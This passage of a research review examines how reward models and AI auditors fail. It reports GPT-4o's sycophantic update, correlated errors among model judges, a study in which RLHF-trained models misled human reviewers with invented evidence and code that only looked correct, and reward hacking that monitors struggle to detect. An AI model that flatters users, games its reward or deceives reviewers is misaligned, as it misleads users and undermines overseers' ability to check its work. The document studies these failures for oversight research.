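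On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

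Before release, offline evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release, and the company began a full rollback on Monday.

The user trial had the same weakness as an audit by the original raters, since users who reward agreement will also favor the more agreeable model. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will let qualitative concerns like theirs block a launch even when the measured results look good.

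Neither case compares base models, so neither shows an effect of scale. OpenAI's successive models differed in their rewards, data and available personalities as well as in strength. The company also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge.

### When the auditor makes the same mistake

A second model can catch a reward model's error only if it doesn't make the same error. The evidence on this comes mainly from language models that answer questions or judge claims, not from reward models with a reward head.

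Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims independently. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. When both models have the same error rate $p$, the formula implies that the second model disagrees with, and so exposes, a share

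$$C = (1-p)(1-\rho)$$

of the first model's errors.

Suppose stronger models lower $p$ from 30% to 10% while $\rho$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of errors exposed falls from 56% to 45%, so each error is harder to find. But the share of false claims that both models accept also falls, from 13.2% to 5.5%. On a fixed set of questions, the developer is better off with the stronger pair. Under optimization the benefit could shrink, because a policy can learn to produce the kinds of false claims that both models still accept.

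Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 public models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes on the models' hidden states as judges. When they compared probes in pairs, the second probe exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one. Choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did, 9.1% compared with 13.3%, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

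Two earlier studies suggest that $\rho$ rises as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where data were available, shared architectures.

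Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would agree if each picked its answers according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models as accurate as those two. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity was higher among the more capable models.

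Goel and colleagues also found that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges favored similar models even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but the effect was usually weaker for larger judges.

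Neither study proves that improving a model causes its errors to resemble those of other models. Some of the trend could come from mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys, since two excellent models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Multiple-choice questions also limit how a model can be wrong, and findings about wrong answers in chemistry may not apply to a preference for flattery. Still, a newer study of language model judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), supports the trend. It found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were more strongly related among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

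A stronger auditor may not be necessary for every task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on the academic test MMLU, a model of the same size from a different family caught errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia, stronger checkers did better, probably because they knew facts that the model they were checking lacked. If the auditor is weaker than the reward model, many of their disagreements will come from the auditor's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves.

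Some errors can be found without labels or a better model by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both has made an error. But the check misses the errors of a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are as consistent as correct ones. As models become more consistent, this check will catch a smaller share of their errors.

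### Human reviewers and convincing errors

People can judge answers by standards that the training labels did not capture, as OpenAI's expert testers did. But using several reviewers does not guarantee this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people working under the same conditions may develop the same biases, which checking whether raters agree would not remove.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether training makes errors harder for people to catch, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem.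 They then gave people three minutes per story question and ten minutes per program to decide whether the answers were correct.

Training made people approve of the answers more often but barely improved correctness. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted, rose in all three settings:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 |
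| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the three to five tests that reviewers wrote, even when the code failed the full set. The reward for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing all the tests. A reward can thus match reviewers' verdicts better than correctness does, and training on it can produce errors that the same reviewers miss.

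*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) makes the story results much less convincing. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation, and that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

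They then reran the setting with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and letting the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the story again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered. Reward hacking did not return, though, which suggests the original result also depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

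Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems, and suggested that a tight limit on program length could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward in that setting came from a deliberately incomplete set of tests, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policies also learned to exploit a weak grader without this problem. Wen and colleagues' figures are weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, and they provide no evidence about stronger reward models because the study did not vary the reward model's base model.

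*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which examined policies rather than reward models, found that reward hacking by stronger policies was harder for a monitoring model to detect. Larger monitors detected more of it.

### When faults become easier to describe

An error can be obvious in a single answer and still be hard to predict. The weak proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiment gave a high score to a tornado as the answer to a riddle about something that holds water. Anybody would notice that mistake, but it doesn't help predict the proxy's next one. ARGO found a preference for accepting a user's premise, which may be invisible in any one conversation, but a developer who knows about it can test for it with many questions that contain false premises. If stronger reward models rely on concepts that people have names for, their faults could become easier to describe even as individual errors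 become harder to spot.

Developers can look for such preferences in the data before they train a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each preference pair. This produced 32 features per dataset, about four of them active for any pair. A language model then described each feature in plain English. Across seven datasets, predicting people's choices from these features gave, on average, 67% of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model gave. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful for understanding the data.

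The written description of one feature revealed a serious fault in votes from a public chatbot comparison site. Answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, even though many of the requests were harmful. When Movva and colleagues then relabeled the affected examples, the resulting reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

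Other methods describe the reward model itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model and condensed them into six suspected biases, including a preference for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such biases improved three reward models on RewardHackBench, the set of professionally disguised flaws discussed earlier. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of scores on named behaviors. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences from a Gemma model instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. This fault was visible in the list of weights, and the researchers could prevent it by requiring that weight to be zero or negative.

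These successes depend on capable language models to write the descriptions, so progress in AI should improve both reward models and the tools for finding their faults. But none of the studies tests whether a stronger base model makes a reward model's preferences easier to describe. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, which leaves out the conflicts between truth and approval that most concern the pessimists. Because they analyzed preference data, their method can't find a leaning that comes from the base model and doesn't appear in the labels, such as the one toward "freedom" or "love".

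Someone also has to decide whether a described preference is a fault. That is easy for broken buttons and for helping with harmful requests. In another of Movva and colleagues' datasets, people were 12 points more likely to choose answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, and 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasized sustainability. A developer may not know whether to correct either of these preferences.
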